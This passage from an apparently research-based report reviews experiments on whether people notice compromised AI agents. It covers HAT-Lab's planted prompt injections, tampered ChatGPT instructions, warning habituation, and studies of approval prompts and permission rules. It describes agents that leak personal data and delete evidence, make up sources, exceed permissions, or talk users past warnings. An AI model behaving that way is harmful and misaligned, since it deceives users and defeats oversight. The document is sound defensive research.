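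The experiment measured ratings, not actions. Nobody had to rely on an answer, and we can't infer from a rating of 4.5 how many people would have entered a password. The session lasted about 45 minutes and used exam questions rather than tasks the participants had chosen. Trust also differed by age. People aged 18 to 24 rated wrong answers only 0.14 points below right ones, while the small group aged 65 and over rated them 1.07 points lower. Experiments with students, such as the first three by Jones and colleagues, may therefore overstate how easily a chatbot would mislead older users.

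The two studies differ on which style is most persuasive. Fan and colleagues found that explanations worked best with a neutral tone and with citations, statistics or formal proofs, and that flattery did worse in most subjects. In the quiz conversations, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, and appeals to authority were associated with failure. But the quiz chatbot chose its own tactics and appealed to authority more often when the person already disagreed with it, so the difficulty of those conversations may explain the failures. Flattery may also work better in a conversation, where the chatbot can tie it to something the person has said, than at the top of a written explanation.

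If trust does wear away mainly through repeated errors that people notice, a careful attacker could easily preserve it by keeping harmful requests rare. The participants in this experiment saw three wrong answers for every right one. A compromised assistant could give hundreds of correct answers for each harmful request, and every correct answer the user could check would help restore any trust lost after the last request.

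## An experiment with 303 people and compromised agents

An attacker can alter the results an agent gives its user. To find out whether people notice, Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform where people work with real agents that the researchers have secretly tampered with. Most of the 303 adults they recruited online missed every attack they encountered.

### Nine agents with planted faults

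Each agent had one job. The researchers altered something it read, remembered or used, and the agent then produced a faulty result.

| The agent's job | What the researchers planted | How the result did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advertisement | The letter spelled "University" as "Universität" |
| Pick the best job candidate | An invisible layer in one candidate's CV | The agent exaggerated that candidate's merits |
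| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a patient's depression questionnaire | A patient who was not severely depressed got a dangerously high risk score |
| Assess an applicant's code | A misleading comment in the code | The agent misjudged the code's quality and security |
| Answer a question from the web | Instructions on a page high in the search results | The agent stopped searching and made up its sources |
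| Suggest a software package | A false guide among the agent's stored documents | It recommended a malicious package with a name like a real one |
| Book an appointment and a flight | Poor separation between the two tasks | It put the user's recent heart surgery in the flight booking |
| Review and answer email | An email containing instructions | It sent personal information to the attacker, then deleted the evidence |
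| Compare ride prices | An altered description of one company's tool | It added $10 to the rival company's fare |

The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In earlier trials, these attacks had worked on that model 98.9% of the time, so nearly every participant encountered the intended fault.

Only some of the faults resemble a harmful request. The software package comes closest, because a programmer who followed the advice would install the attacker's program. The inflated fare steered people towards a purchase, and the false candidate ranking steered them towards a bad hire. The email and booking agents did the damage without any action by the user. No agent asked the user to share a password, pay a stranger or run a command on their computer. The experiment was therefore more a test of whether people notice tampered work than of whether they resist a harmful request.

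### Three tasks and eight questions

About half of the participants used AI every day, and another 36% used it frequently. Most (89%) had a university degree. After a survey about their attitudes and a short tutorial, each person did three of the nine tasks, playing a role such as a project manager choosing a candidate.

The tasks came in fixed sets of three. One set combined the cover letters, the job candidates and the ride prices. Another combined the bookings, the email and the web search. The third combined the medical report with both coding tasks, and the researchers gave it to people with relevant backgrounds.

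The questionnaire for the cover-letter task had eight questions. The first five asked how many letters the person had reviewed in detail, whether the letters met their expectations, what they had relied on to judge them, how much they trusted them, and how stressed they felt. The sixth and seventh asked whether they had noticed anything odd and, if so, what. The study's two detection rates come from the answers to these two questions.

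In the eighth question, participants learned that one letter contained manipulated content and rated how serious such a problem would be. Li and colleagues report severity ratings for all nine scenarios, so the other forms presumably revealed their attacks too. Anyone who filled in the forms in order would have known about one attack before saying whether they had noticed the next. This should have made people more suspicious, so the detection rate without forewarning may be lower than the published one.

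### How many people noticed

Participants who had seen only a static notice at the start of the session had the lowest detection rate. They noticed something wrong 8.6% of the time and correctly described the attack 2.7% of the time.

Li and colleagues present these figures as shares of users, but the numbers fit shares of completed tasks. The 183 people in this group did 549 tasks, and 8.6% of 549 is 47. Even if 47 different people each noticed one attack, the other 136 would have missed all three of theirs. Across the whole experiment, including the people who got stronger warnings, 85 of the 303 noticed at least one attack.

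Some of the 47 were probably false alarms. An answer of "unsure" counted as noticing, and only about 15 of the 47 answers described the attack correctly. The other people may have sensed the attack without being able to explain it, or may have disliked something harmless, such as the tone of a letter. The experiment had no group with untampered agents, which would have shown how often people report something odd when nothing is wrong.

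### Who noticed

Technical expertise did not help participants notice the attacks. Under the static notice, people with advanced computing or coding skills noticed 6.8% of the attacks, and the other participants noticed 9.6%. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts check the quality of an agent's work but assume the agent itself is sound.

The evidence that experts did worse is weak. They also noticed a smaller share of attacks than other users under both of the stronger warnings, but even with all three groups combined, the gap (12.3% compared with 15.2%) could be due to chance. The experts were also more likely to get the set with the coding tasks, so they may have faced harder attacks. On the malicious package, experts noticed none of the attacks and other users noticed 8.1%. On the code assessment, the rates were 9.1% and 13.5%. Only about 20 experts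 and 40 other users did each task, so a few people account for each of these gaps.

Trust during the task was much more strongly linked to detection. People who trusted the agent's output slightly or not at all noticed 23.2% of the attacks, compared with 7.0% for people who trusted it at least moderately. Noticing an attack may have lowered their trust, rather than the reverse, because they rated their trust after seeing the output, and someone who had spotted a false citation would naturally give a low rating. People who had low trust in AI before the session, when nobody had seen an attack, noticed 8.2% of the attacks, and people who had high trust noticed 8.3%.

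The percentages imply that about 59 of the 75 detections in this analysis came from people who still had at least moderate trust in the output. This fits the laptop experiment, in which some people doubted the chatbot and followed it anyway.

The total of 75 is lower than the 128 detections in the results for the three warnings. Li and colleagues may have counted only correct descriptions in the total of 75, so the comparisons by trust, age and AI use would be based on a stricter definition of detection than the 8.6% figure.

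The same analysis provides the study's closest evidence on long-term use. People who used AI occasionally or less noticed 10.3% of the attacks, and people who used it frequently or every day noticed 8.0%. The difference was not statistically significant. Only 39 people were in the lighter group, so the data are compatible with heavier users doing up to about eight percentage points worse or three better.

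Even a precise figure would be weak evidence about a familiar assistant, because the question covered how often people used AI or automated systems of any kind. Someone who opens a different chatbot each day would count as a heavy user. None of the participants had worked with the HAT-Lab agents before, so familiarity with those agents could not have made them less careful or helped them notice a change.

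People under 35 noticed 9.4% of the attacks and older people 5.5%, whereas in Fan and colleagues' exam experiment the oldest group was best at distrusting wrong answers. The tasks may explain the difference, since general knowledge helps with exam questions, while people who use AI agents a lot may find their output easier to judge. Neither result justifies treating any age group as safe.

Participants noticed more attacks when they relied on their own judgement. They named it as a basis for their assessment in 37% of tasks, and noticed 19.6% of the attacks in those tasks. Li and colleagues compare this with the overall average of 14.1%, which includes the same tasks. In the remaining tasks, participants noticed about 10.8% of attacks, so the gap is wider than the published one.

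### Why people missed the attacks

Many participants were concentrating on the task. One said they had seen no risk alerts because "I was more focused on solving problems". Others stopped checking early, like the student who "only checked the first few things". Spot-checking is reasonable with an ordinary tool, where a few correct results suggest that the rest are correct, but it fails when an attacker has changed only one item in a list.

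Supervising an agent can narrow a person's attention in the same way. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes people who watched an agent use websites with dark patterns, designs that steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. Supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because people stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they followed the agent's path through the page and paid less attention to the rest, so they could miss a dark pattern that the agent had passed over.

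Li and colleagues also propose that people first find an agent useful, then check it less, and finally let it decide for them. This effect would be important in someone who has used an assistant for a year. However, the evidence is comments from different people after one short session, and the study did not follow any participant through the stages. The sequence is a plausible prediction that a longer study could test.

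The researchers' claim that people recognise risk but fail to act on it is harder to accept. Participants rated the medical attack the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. They gave that rating when answering the question that revealed the attack, so it is not evidence that they recognised the risk while they worked.

### Three kinds of warning

Each participant got one of three warnings. The static notice appeared once, at the beginning. The persistent reminder showed a small icon and a caution beside every answer from the agent. The interruptive alert appeared when the agent produced suspicious output, and stopped the person's work until they acknowledged it.

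Detection was 8.6% with the static notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. The rate of correct descriptions rose from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alert. So among people who noticed something, about a third could say what it was with the static notice, compared with about two-thirds with the alert.

Every group in the experiment got some kind of notice, and the static one was the weakest. The rate with no warning at all is therefore unknown, but the static notice probably did not raise it much, since only 24% of the people who got it remembered seeing it.

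The five-point gap between the reminder and the alert could be due to chance. Both did clearly better than the static notice, but the paper gives two different sets of group sizes. The method section says the researchers randomly assigned 101 people to the notice, 103 to the reminder and 99 to the alert. The results section lists 183, 60 and 60, and the reported percentages fit those numbers. If the researchers did not assign everyone randomly, for example because they tested the stronger warnings later, differences between the people in each group might explain part of the improvement.

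The alert also had an advantage over one in a real product, because the researchers had planted the attacks and knew what suspicious output would look like. A real product has to detect unknown attacks, so it will miss some and sometimes interrupt harmless work. Every task in the experiment contained an attack, so the results do not show how people would treat an alert that was usually wrong. Studies of browser warnings suggest that they would start to ignore it.

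Even under these favourable conditions, people who got the alert reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of their tasks.

### Warnings work when the user can check

The alert helped far more with some tasks than with others. Li and colleagues pick out four.

| The agent's job | Detection with static notice | Detection with interruptive alert |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from the web | 9.8% | 50% |
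| Write cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Review and answer email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Compare ride prices | 7.9% | 15% |

The researchers attribute the pattern to how much effort checking takes. Anyone who rereads the letter can see a strange spelling, and a quick search shows that a made-up source doesn't exist. Checking travel options or whether an email is authentic takes longer, and they think people gave up and guessed.

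Effort may not be the whole explanation. The email agent had deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply, so even a careful person might have found nothing to inspect. The person comparing rides saw two prices from the same compromised agent and probably had no independent source for either. In both cases the alert warned people to be suspicious but gave them no way to check whether their suspicion was right.

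About 20 people did each task with the alert, so 50% is roughly ten people and 15% is roughly three. The difference between the two easy tasks and the two hard ones is probably real, but the exact percentages could change a lot in a larger experiment.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supports the general point that people can be as confident after checking the wrong thing as after checking the right one. In that study, 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was much the same on every task, although they found defects far more often on some tasks than on others.

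Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing users the evidence in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, which the agent then asks permission to send to the auditor. The request seems harmless because the recipient is correct and the filename looks ordinary.

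The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary approval prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. When the screen also showed the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's actions, they approved 32.5%. Another design presented the same facts as the log but added a sentence, with links to the evidence, explaining what the action would do, such as sending a file built from the full invoice records. With this design, people approved 24.2%.

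Most of the improvement came from supplying the missing facts. The further drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance. With better prompts, people also took longer to decide, typically 33 seconds with the last design compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt, and refused slightly more of the harmless requests. The volunteers only had to judge requests, and half of those were unsafe. Someone who is busy with their own work and sees an unsafe request once a year would probably be more likely to approve it.

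Lit and colleagues suggest another way to make checking easier. A company's chatbot could show its security advice separately from its directions to menus and buttons, and link the advice to policy documents on a server the company controls. Employees would then be less likely to believe bad advice just because the directions worked. Nobody has tested this design, and the researchers warn that an attacker might redirect the links to a phishing page.

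### Warnings that made people trust the agent more

Some participants took the warnings as evidence that the system was safe. Li and colleagues found that participants who got the reminder or the alert and still missed the attack often reported a larger rise in trust than those who had seen only the static notice. One computing professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". The warnings may have reassured people by showing that someone had thought about the danger.

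People who saw a warning but missed the attack became more confident in a compromised agent. If this also happened with a familiar assistant, each warning a user dismissed after finding no problem might make the next harmful request more believable. The experiment did not follow participants long enough to test this, and it relied on their own accounts of how their trust had changed.

Li and colleagues also argue that people welcome interruptions, because the group with the alert found the experience the most pleasant. But that group's high score came mainly from people who missed the attack despite the alert. They rated the experience 4.59 out of 5, while those who noticed the attack rated it 3.96.

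A tool that helps people check an agent's work can have the same effect as a warning. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's steps made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. The researchers think the display's green check marks may have contributed, because some appeared next to requirements the agent had not met.

### From noticing to acting

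Even if everyone who noticed an attack refused to go along with it, a detection rate of 8.6% would only mean that at most about 91% of people complied. The platform recorded participants' clicks and messages, so the researchers might be able to count how many people chose what the attacker wanted, but they report only what people noticed.

A much smaller experiment, *Beware EviLLM* (2026), did measure the act. Its 21 participants each wrote two short programs with ChatGPT's help, one to store comments from a website and one to encrypt text. For eight of them, the researchers had altered ChatGPT's Custom Instructions, which it applies to every conversation. The other 13 used a browser with a malicious add-on that swapped the code when they copied it from ChatGPT. Both attacks planted a security flaw in each program.

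Seventeen of the 21 (81%, 95% confidence interval about 58% to 95%) submitted both programs with the flaws in them. Only two reported anything odd. One submitted flawed code anyway. The other submitted clean code, but thought the strange text was left over from an earlier participant's copying and pasting.

Most of the participants were graduate students with formal security training, so ignorance of security is an unlikely explanation. The tasks required them to use ChatGPT, and a flaw in a practice program would have harmed nobody. The rate applies to harm hidden in work the user had asked for, whereas a request for a password is visible, and people have at least heard that they should be careful with such requests.

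In the programming experiment, people who said they more often considered that ChatGPT's output might be malicious submitted fewer flaws, while considering ordinary errors made almost no difference. The researchers examined several traits in a small group, so this may be a coincidence. But it is plausible, because someone looking for ordinary errors tests whether the program runs, and a planted flaw doesn't stop it from running.

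### Practice with simulated attacks

Li and colleagues want people to learn about such attacks by experiencing them. They call HAT-Lab a prototype "security flight simulator", in which someone can fall for a tampered agent without losing anything. They think this would teach people more than a general warning to be careful.

The evidence is what participants said afterwards. Among those who got the reminder or the alert and noticed an attack, more than 90% said they would be more cautious with agents in future. Their worries also shifted from privacy in general to data leaks between an agent's tools. Of all participants, 84.5% said they were likely to recommend the experience to others.

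Participants gave these answers minutes after a session about AI safety, when "yes" was the obvious reply. People who had noticed an attack may also have been more careful to begin with. The researchers did not bring anyone back a month later to face another compromised agent, although studies of phishing training have used similar follow-up tests.

When participants chose the protections they wanted, 61.1% picked real-time warnings about risky output, more than any other option, and 54.1% picked limits on what an agent can do without the user's consent. Such limits could have stopped the email agent from sending personal information to the attacker even if the user had noticed nothing, as long as the user did not approve the message when asked.

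## Habituation, warnings and approval prompts

An approval prompt stops a harmful action only if the user reads it, and people look less closely at a prompt each time they see it. Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson, Brock Kirwan and their colleagues have done the most detailed work on how people get used to security warnings, measuring the effect in brain activity, eye movements and decisions. Anthropic has since published figures on the approval prompts in its coding agent.

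### What repetition does to attention

Attention to a repeated message falls within a few showings. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message dropped from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds over three exposures. Some of that drop is harmless, since nobody needs to read the same text three times, but people can also stop noticing when the text changes. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2013 experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed immediately. In a later experiment, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

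Brain imaging suggests that people's response to repeated warnings starts to decline before they make any decision. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* quotes the abstract of an early study that found a "dramatic drop" in activity in the brain's visual centres after only the second exposure to a warning.

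In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) examined whether people get used to warnings more slowly than to ordinary screens. They showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 screenshots of programs such as Word, six times each. Some brain regions responded more strongly to the warnings, including one that other researchers have linked to expecting something bad. But in those regions the response faded about as quickly for warnings as for screenshots, and it kept fading through all six showings. Activity rose in two regions associated with mind-wandering. So people's brains seem to register that a warning is serious but still get used to it.

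In a longer test, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. The average number of fixations (points where the eye rests) fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the previous day's decline.

In that experiment, the researchers varied the appearance of half the warnings between showings by adding a symbol, turning the background red, or making the warning jiggle or grow. Within a day, the number of times participants fixated on an unchanging warning fell by about 0.31 with each further showing, compared with about 0.20 for a changing one. The participants saw 160 warning images a day, far more than anyone would see in ordinary use, and had nothing at stake. The scans can explain why people might miss a warning, but they don't measure how often people would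 disobey one.

### Three weeks of permission warnings

To measure disobedience, Vance and colleagues had 102 students use an app store on their own Android phones for three weeks. Every weekday, each student installed and ranked three of ten apps. Before each installation, the store listed the app's permission requests. The researchers had built the store but pretended to have no connection with it. They told students not to install any app whose list included charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording sound at any time or selling their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started.

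Students saw about five warnings a day, and more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. At first, students rejected the risky apps 87% of the time. After three weeks, the rate was 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

The students still knew which permissions were dangerous. At the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden ones at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones. But they may have learned that nothing bad happened to people who installed the apps, and a student who reasoned this way would disobey even a warning they had read carefully. The comparison between the groups suggests that inattention mattered more, because changing a warning's appearance gives no new information about risk and still prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

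The students took part for course credit and a small payment, and 32 of the original 134 dropped out within the first seven days. The study lasted three weeks, which is too short to show whether people would eventually get used to the changes themselves. Each student saw about 70 warnings, and a programmer working with an AI agent could see that many prompts in a day or two.

### How harmless notices weaken serious ones

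People can also become habituated to a warning they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) describes an online experiment in which habituation to a frequent notice unrelated to security carried over to a security warning that appeared only once. People paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to obey it, and the researchers ruled out tiredness as the cause. The carryover was greater when the warning looked and felt more like the notice.

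A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and another brain-imaging study. It argues that the carry-over is unconscious, so it may affect even people who can easily identify the warning. Designers can reduce it by making warnings look different or having people respond to them differently.

This is a problem for personal assistants because they usually ask for approval in the same way, whatever the action. A prompt to read a calendar and a prompt to send a tax return to a stranger may appear in the same box with the same "Allow" button. Months of calendar prompts could weaken a user's response to the first dangerous one. Vance and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Sunshine and colleagues in which participants remembered their answers to earlier warnings and repeated them for new ones, even when the risk was different.

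An assistant's maker could reserve one colour, position or gesture for prompts to approve actions that move money or send data outside the user's accounts. The experiments support that design, though none tested it with an assistant. It would work only if these prompts were rare, since users would get used to them too.

### Warnings that block the way

A warning can also hold attention by stopping people from continuing until they respond. In 2008, Serge Egelman and colleagues sent people simulated phishing emails and observed how they reacted to browser warnings. Most people heeded interruptive alerts, which blocked the false page until they made a choice, but hardly anyone heeded a passive warning that left the page usable. In HAT-Lab's comparison, an interruptive alert also helped more than a static notice, although both helped far less than the interruptive alerts in the 2008 study.

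People habituate even to alerts that interrupt them. According to Vance and colleagues, people in Egelman's experiment who recognised a warning as one they had seen before were more likely to ignore it. This is only a correlation, and people who habitually ignore warnings will also have seen more of them.

The position of a warning matters too. In 2019, Justin Petelka and colleagues compared the usual banner at the top of a suspicious email with a warning beside the suspicious link, and found that people clicked on fewer phishing links when the warning was beside the link. The most effective version disabled the original link, so people had to click the full address shown in the warning to continue.

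Someone who reads only an assistant's summary may never see either warning. An email program can mark a link in the original message, but the summary is new text, and the assistant may copy the link without the mark. The assistant's app would have to check the link again and show its own warning.

### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each action. In August 2026 the company replaced this default with "auto mode", in which a separate AI model checks actions and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the decision with data on how users had responded to the prompts.

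Users approved 97% of the prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this does not prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to object when asked about something larger. Many had also found ways to avoid the prompts. For example, 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or chosen not to be asked again about terminal commands.

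Anthropic also ran the experiment that comes closest to directly measuring compliance with an agent's harmful request. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused, a compliance rate of 86.4%.

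Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with habituation, and it happened within one sitting rather than over three weeks. But Anthropic does not say that it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random, so the drop may have other causes. For example, people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

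The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they were working on somebody else's project in an environment made for the study and would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. Anthropic also had a product to promote, and the poor performance of human reviewers supported its case. On the other hand, the text of the command made the danger plain, whereas an attacker would try to disguise it.

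The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so adding an ordinary prompt after the check would have raised the share of blocked commands by less than one percentage point.

### Less care or better-aimed care

These testers saw all of their prompts in one session, so their results can't show how people's behavior changes over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users of Claude Code by the number of sessions they had completed. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without approving any actions in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

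Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next pause.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have stopped approving every step and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. The company argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that these users' higher interruption rate may reflect better instincts about when to do so. On this reading, long-time users no longer waste attention on routine prompts and have more left for real problems.

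The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a more sceptical view, noting that experienced users grant agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Auto-approval has doubled in the meantime, so a larger share of the agent's actions is neither checked beforehand nor interrupted afterwards.

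The change in settings alone could also produce some of the extra interruptions. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose the share of auto-approved sessions rose from 20% to 40%, people's habits within each type of session stayed the same, and every session had the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the others. A gap that large seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also watch the agent somewhat more actively.

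The reasons for the interruptions matter more for social engineering than their number. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%). In another 17% of cases, they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Suspicion of an attack was not among the five most common reasons. Programmers may well be getting better at noticing when an agent misunderstands their task, but that is a different skill from noticing a request that somebody has planted in its output.

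The experienced group is unusual too. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before then. Both readings are therefore compatible with the testers' results. Experienced users may supervise the work better while becoming less likely to examine any particular request.

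### Better approval prompts

If people approve too much because prompts tell them too little, more informative prompts should help. Hossain and colleagues found that they did help in the experiment with invoices and other office tasks. They tested the three designs already described and also a prompt that added only the exact details of the pending action, such as the file and the recipient.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, instead let people set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, calendar changes and a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and announcing publicly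 that the user was travelling.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to them for approval. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Study and design | Unsafe or unrequested actions blocked | Legitimate actions refused | Time |
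|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: ordinary prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds per decision |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's restriction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts with a statement of consequences | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |
| Yan: approval of every action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 142 seconds for the whole day |
| Model review, with prompts for the rest | 53.9% | 3.1% | 120 seconds |
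| User's own rules | 39.6% | also low | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the statement of consequences took about five seconds less than the log, but people rated both designs much more demanding than an ordinary prompt. At 33 seconds each, 30 prompts a day would take more than 16 minutes. An assistant could reserve this design for its most serious actions, but it would then need a reliable way to identify them.

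The statement did not help when the violation depended on a connection across several earlier steps. In those cases, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the statement and seven of 30 with the log. Each participant also made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether people would start to skip the statement after a month.

Despite having more control, people in Yan's study who wrote their own rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who had to approve each action, after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The rule writers spent slightly less time on supervision, but that difference could be due to chance.

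The main reason was that people usually put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the prompts came, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead did so automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is less clear why people in the rules group approved more when asked. Setting rules may have made them feel that the system was already protecting them, much as some HAT-Lab participants took a warning as a sign of safety. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment. Some of the actions were merely unrequested. A traveller may want $12 travel insurance, and nearly everybody in all three groups approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. It is more worrying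 that 74% of the people in the rules group who were asked let the assistant read private messages, compared with 35% of those who were asked to approve every action.

In Yan's second group, the model removed eight harmless prompts and left ten, seven of which concerned unrequested actions. This group blocked those actions slightly less often than the group with 18 prompts, though it should have blocked them more often if harmless prompts had dulled people's attention. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, too short for much habituation, so the result suggests that people can approve unwanted actions for reasons that fewer prompts would not remove. Some may have thought the actions useful.

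*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that sits between an assistant and its tools and combines fewer prompts with narrower permissions. If the assistant tries to search for a price list, for example, the user can allow searches of the sales folder but not the whole computer. ConLeash then allows similar searches without a prompt, but prompts the user again if the assistant tries to search outside that folder. It also enforces absolute rules that users write in ordinary language, such as never sending a tax form to anybody.

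Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary permission prompts. Before the experiment, only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. With ConLeash, they gave lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions, each time for only a limited set of actions, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. ConLeash handled 41.9% of the assistant's actions without a new prompt.

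The researchers tested the software on 984 recorded and artificial tasks. It caught 99.4% of the actions that exceeded a permission or broke a rule, and let 98.3% of harmless actions through without a prompt. For most of the caught actions, the software then has to ask a person, who may click "Allow". The experiment did not measure how many harmful or legitimate actions people refused. The researchers report that applying the rules takes 8.2 milliseconds, but a language model first has to interpret each action, which takes 4.7 seconds unless this was done beforehand.

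ConLeash also detected 278 of 291 cases in which real agents had gone beyond an earlier permission, while Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. This result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's figure of 89% because the tests counted different things. Auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and deleting a folder in another project may look routine. A request planted by an attacker could look just as routine. An assistant that sends a normal-looking file to a slightly wrong address would be hard to catch without knowing what the user had agreed to.

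### When the assistant writes the misleading words

In most of these experiments, the prompt described the action accurately. A compromised assistant could describe the action falsely, or describe it accurately but give a false reason for it. Yan's prompts, for example, deliberately made no recommendation, but a compromised assistant could claim in the line above the prompt that the user needed to approve the step to avoid losing their work.

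Such an explanation can strongly influence even experts. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time. If each decision had two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. The questions had more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent did no harm, and the analysts might have resisted an obviously bad suggestion. But users are often similarly unsure how to answer an approval prompt, and the agent's opinion may then determine their answer.

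A prompt is therefore safer if its facts come from a source the assistant cannot change. In Hossain and colleagues' design, a separate program records what the agent does and never uses the agent's own account. The screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, and the program checks again if the details change after the user has reviewed them. The screen also shows when part of the record is missing. An attacker who controls the assistant's words could still argue for the action, but could not make that screen describe the full invoice records as "summary totals".

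The recorder only helps if it finds the problem. In a test without human reviewers, the system detected 89.2% of 120 unsafe situations. When the researchers let it block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Blocking an action, rather than asking the user for approval, also gives the assistant no chance to talk the user into it.

The same is true of Yan's "never" rules and ConLeash's absolute ones, which a user sets before the attacker's text arrives. But people rarely choose "never", and both systems have to identify what a tool does. Yan's program relied on descriptions from the tools' makers, and in a simulation where nobody tried to deceive it, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. ConLeash's designers assume that the tools are not malicious, so the system might not stop an attack through a tampered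 add-on.

All these protections apply to actions the assistant takes. They do not protect against a false sign-in notice in a summary, or an instruction to paste a command into the computer, because the user takes the harmful step outside the assistant, where no approval prompt appears. Auto mode does examine some of the material the assistant reads, but when it finds a likely prompt injection, it adds a warning to the text the model sees, so the user depends on the model to respond correctly.

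Protection against these requests has to come from the software the user acts in. A browser can block a known phishing page whether the link came from an email or an assistant, and an operating system can warn about a command before running it. A bank can show the recipient's name and the amount in its own app and ask the user to confirm the payment. These warnings work even if the assistant notices nothing wrong, and a compromised assistant cannot delete or reword them.

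An attacker can still use the assistant to explain away a browser's security warnings. The assistant might say, for example, that the browser "may show a security warning, which is normal for new devices". A user who had already clicked through many such warnings would find this easy to believe, and would have heard the innocent explanation from a source they trusted before the real warning appeared. An attacker could also have the assistant produce a reassuring message that looks like the browser's own, so genuine warnings should appear in a part of the screen where the assistant cannot write. None of these experiments tested whether people obey an outside warning after their own assistant has told them to ignore it.

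## Phishing training and what it achieves

When warnings and approval prompts fail, the user's suspicion is the last protection. Many employers try to strengthen it with a yearly security course and simulated phishing emails. Staff who click on these emails often see a short lesson immediately, which is called embedded training. Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, call the value of phishing simulations "a hotly-debated topic". The largest field experiments found small benefits, no benefit, or slight harm.

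### Eight months at a San Diego health system

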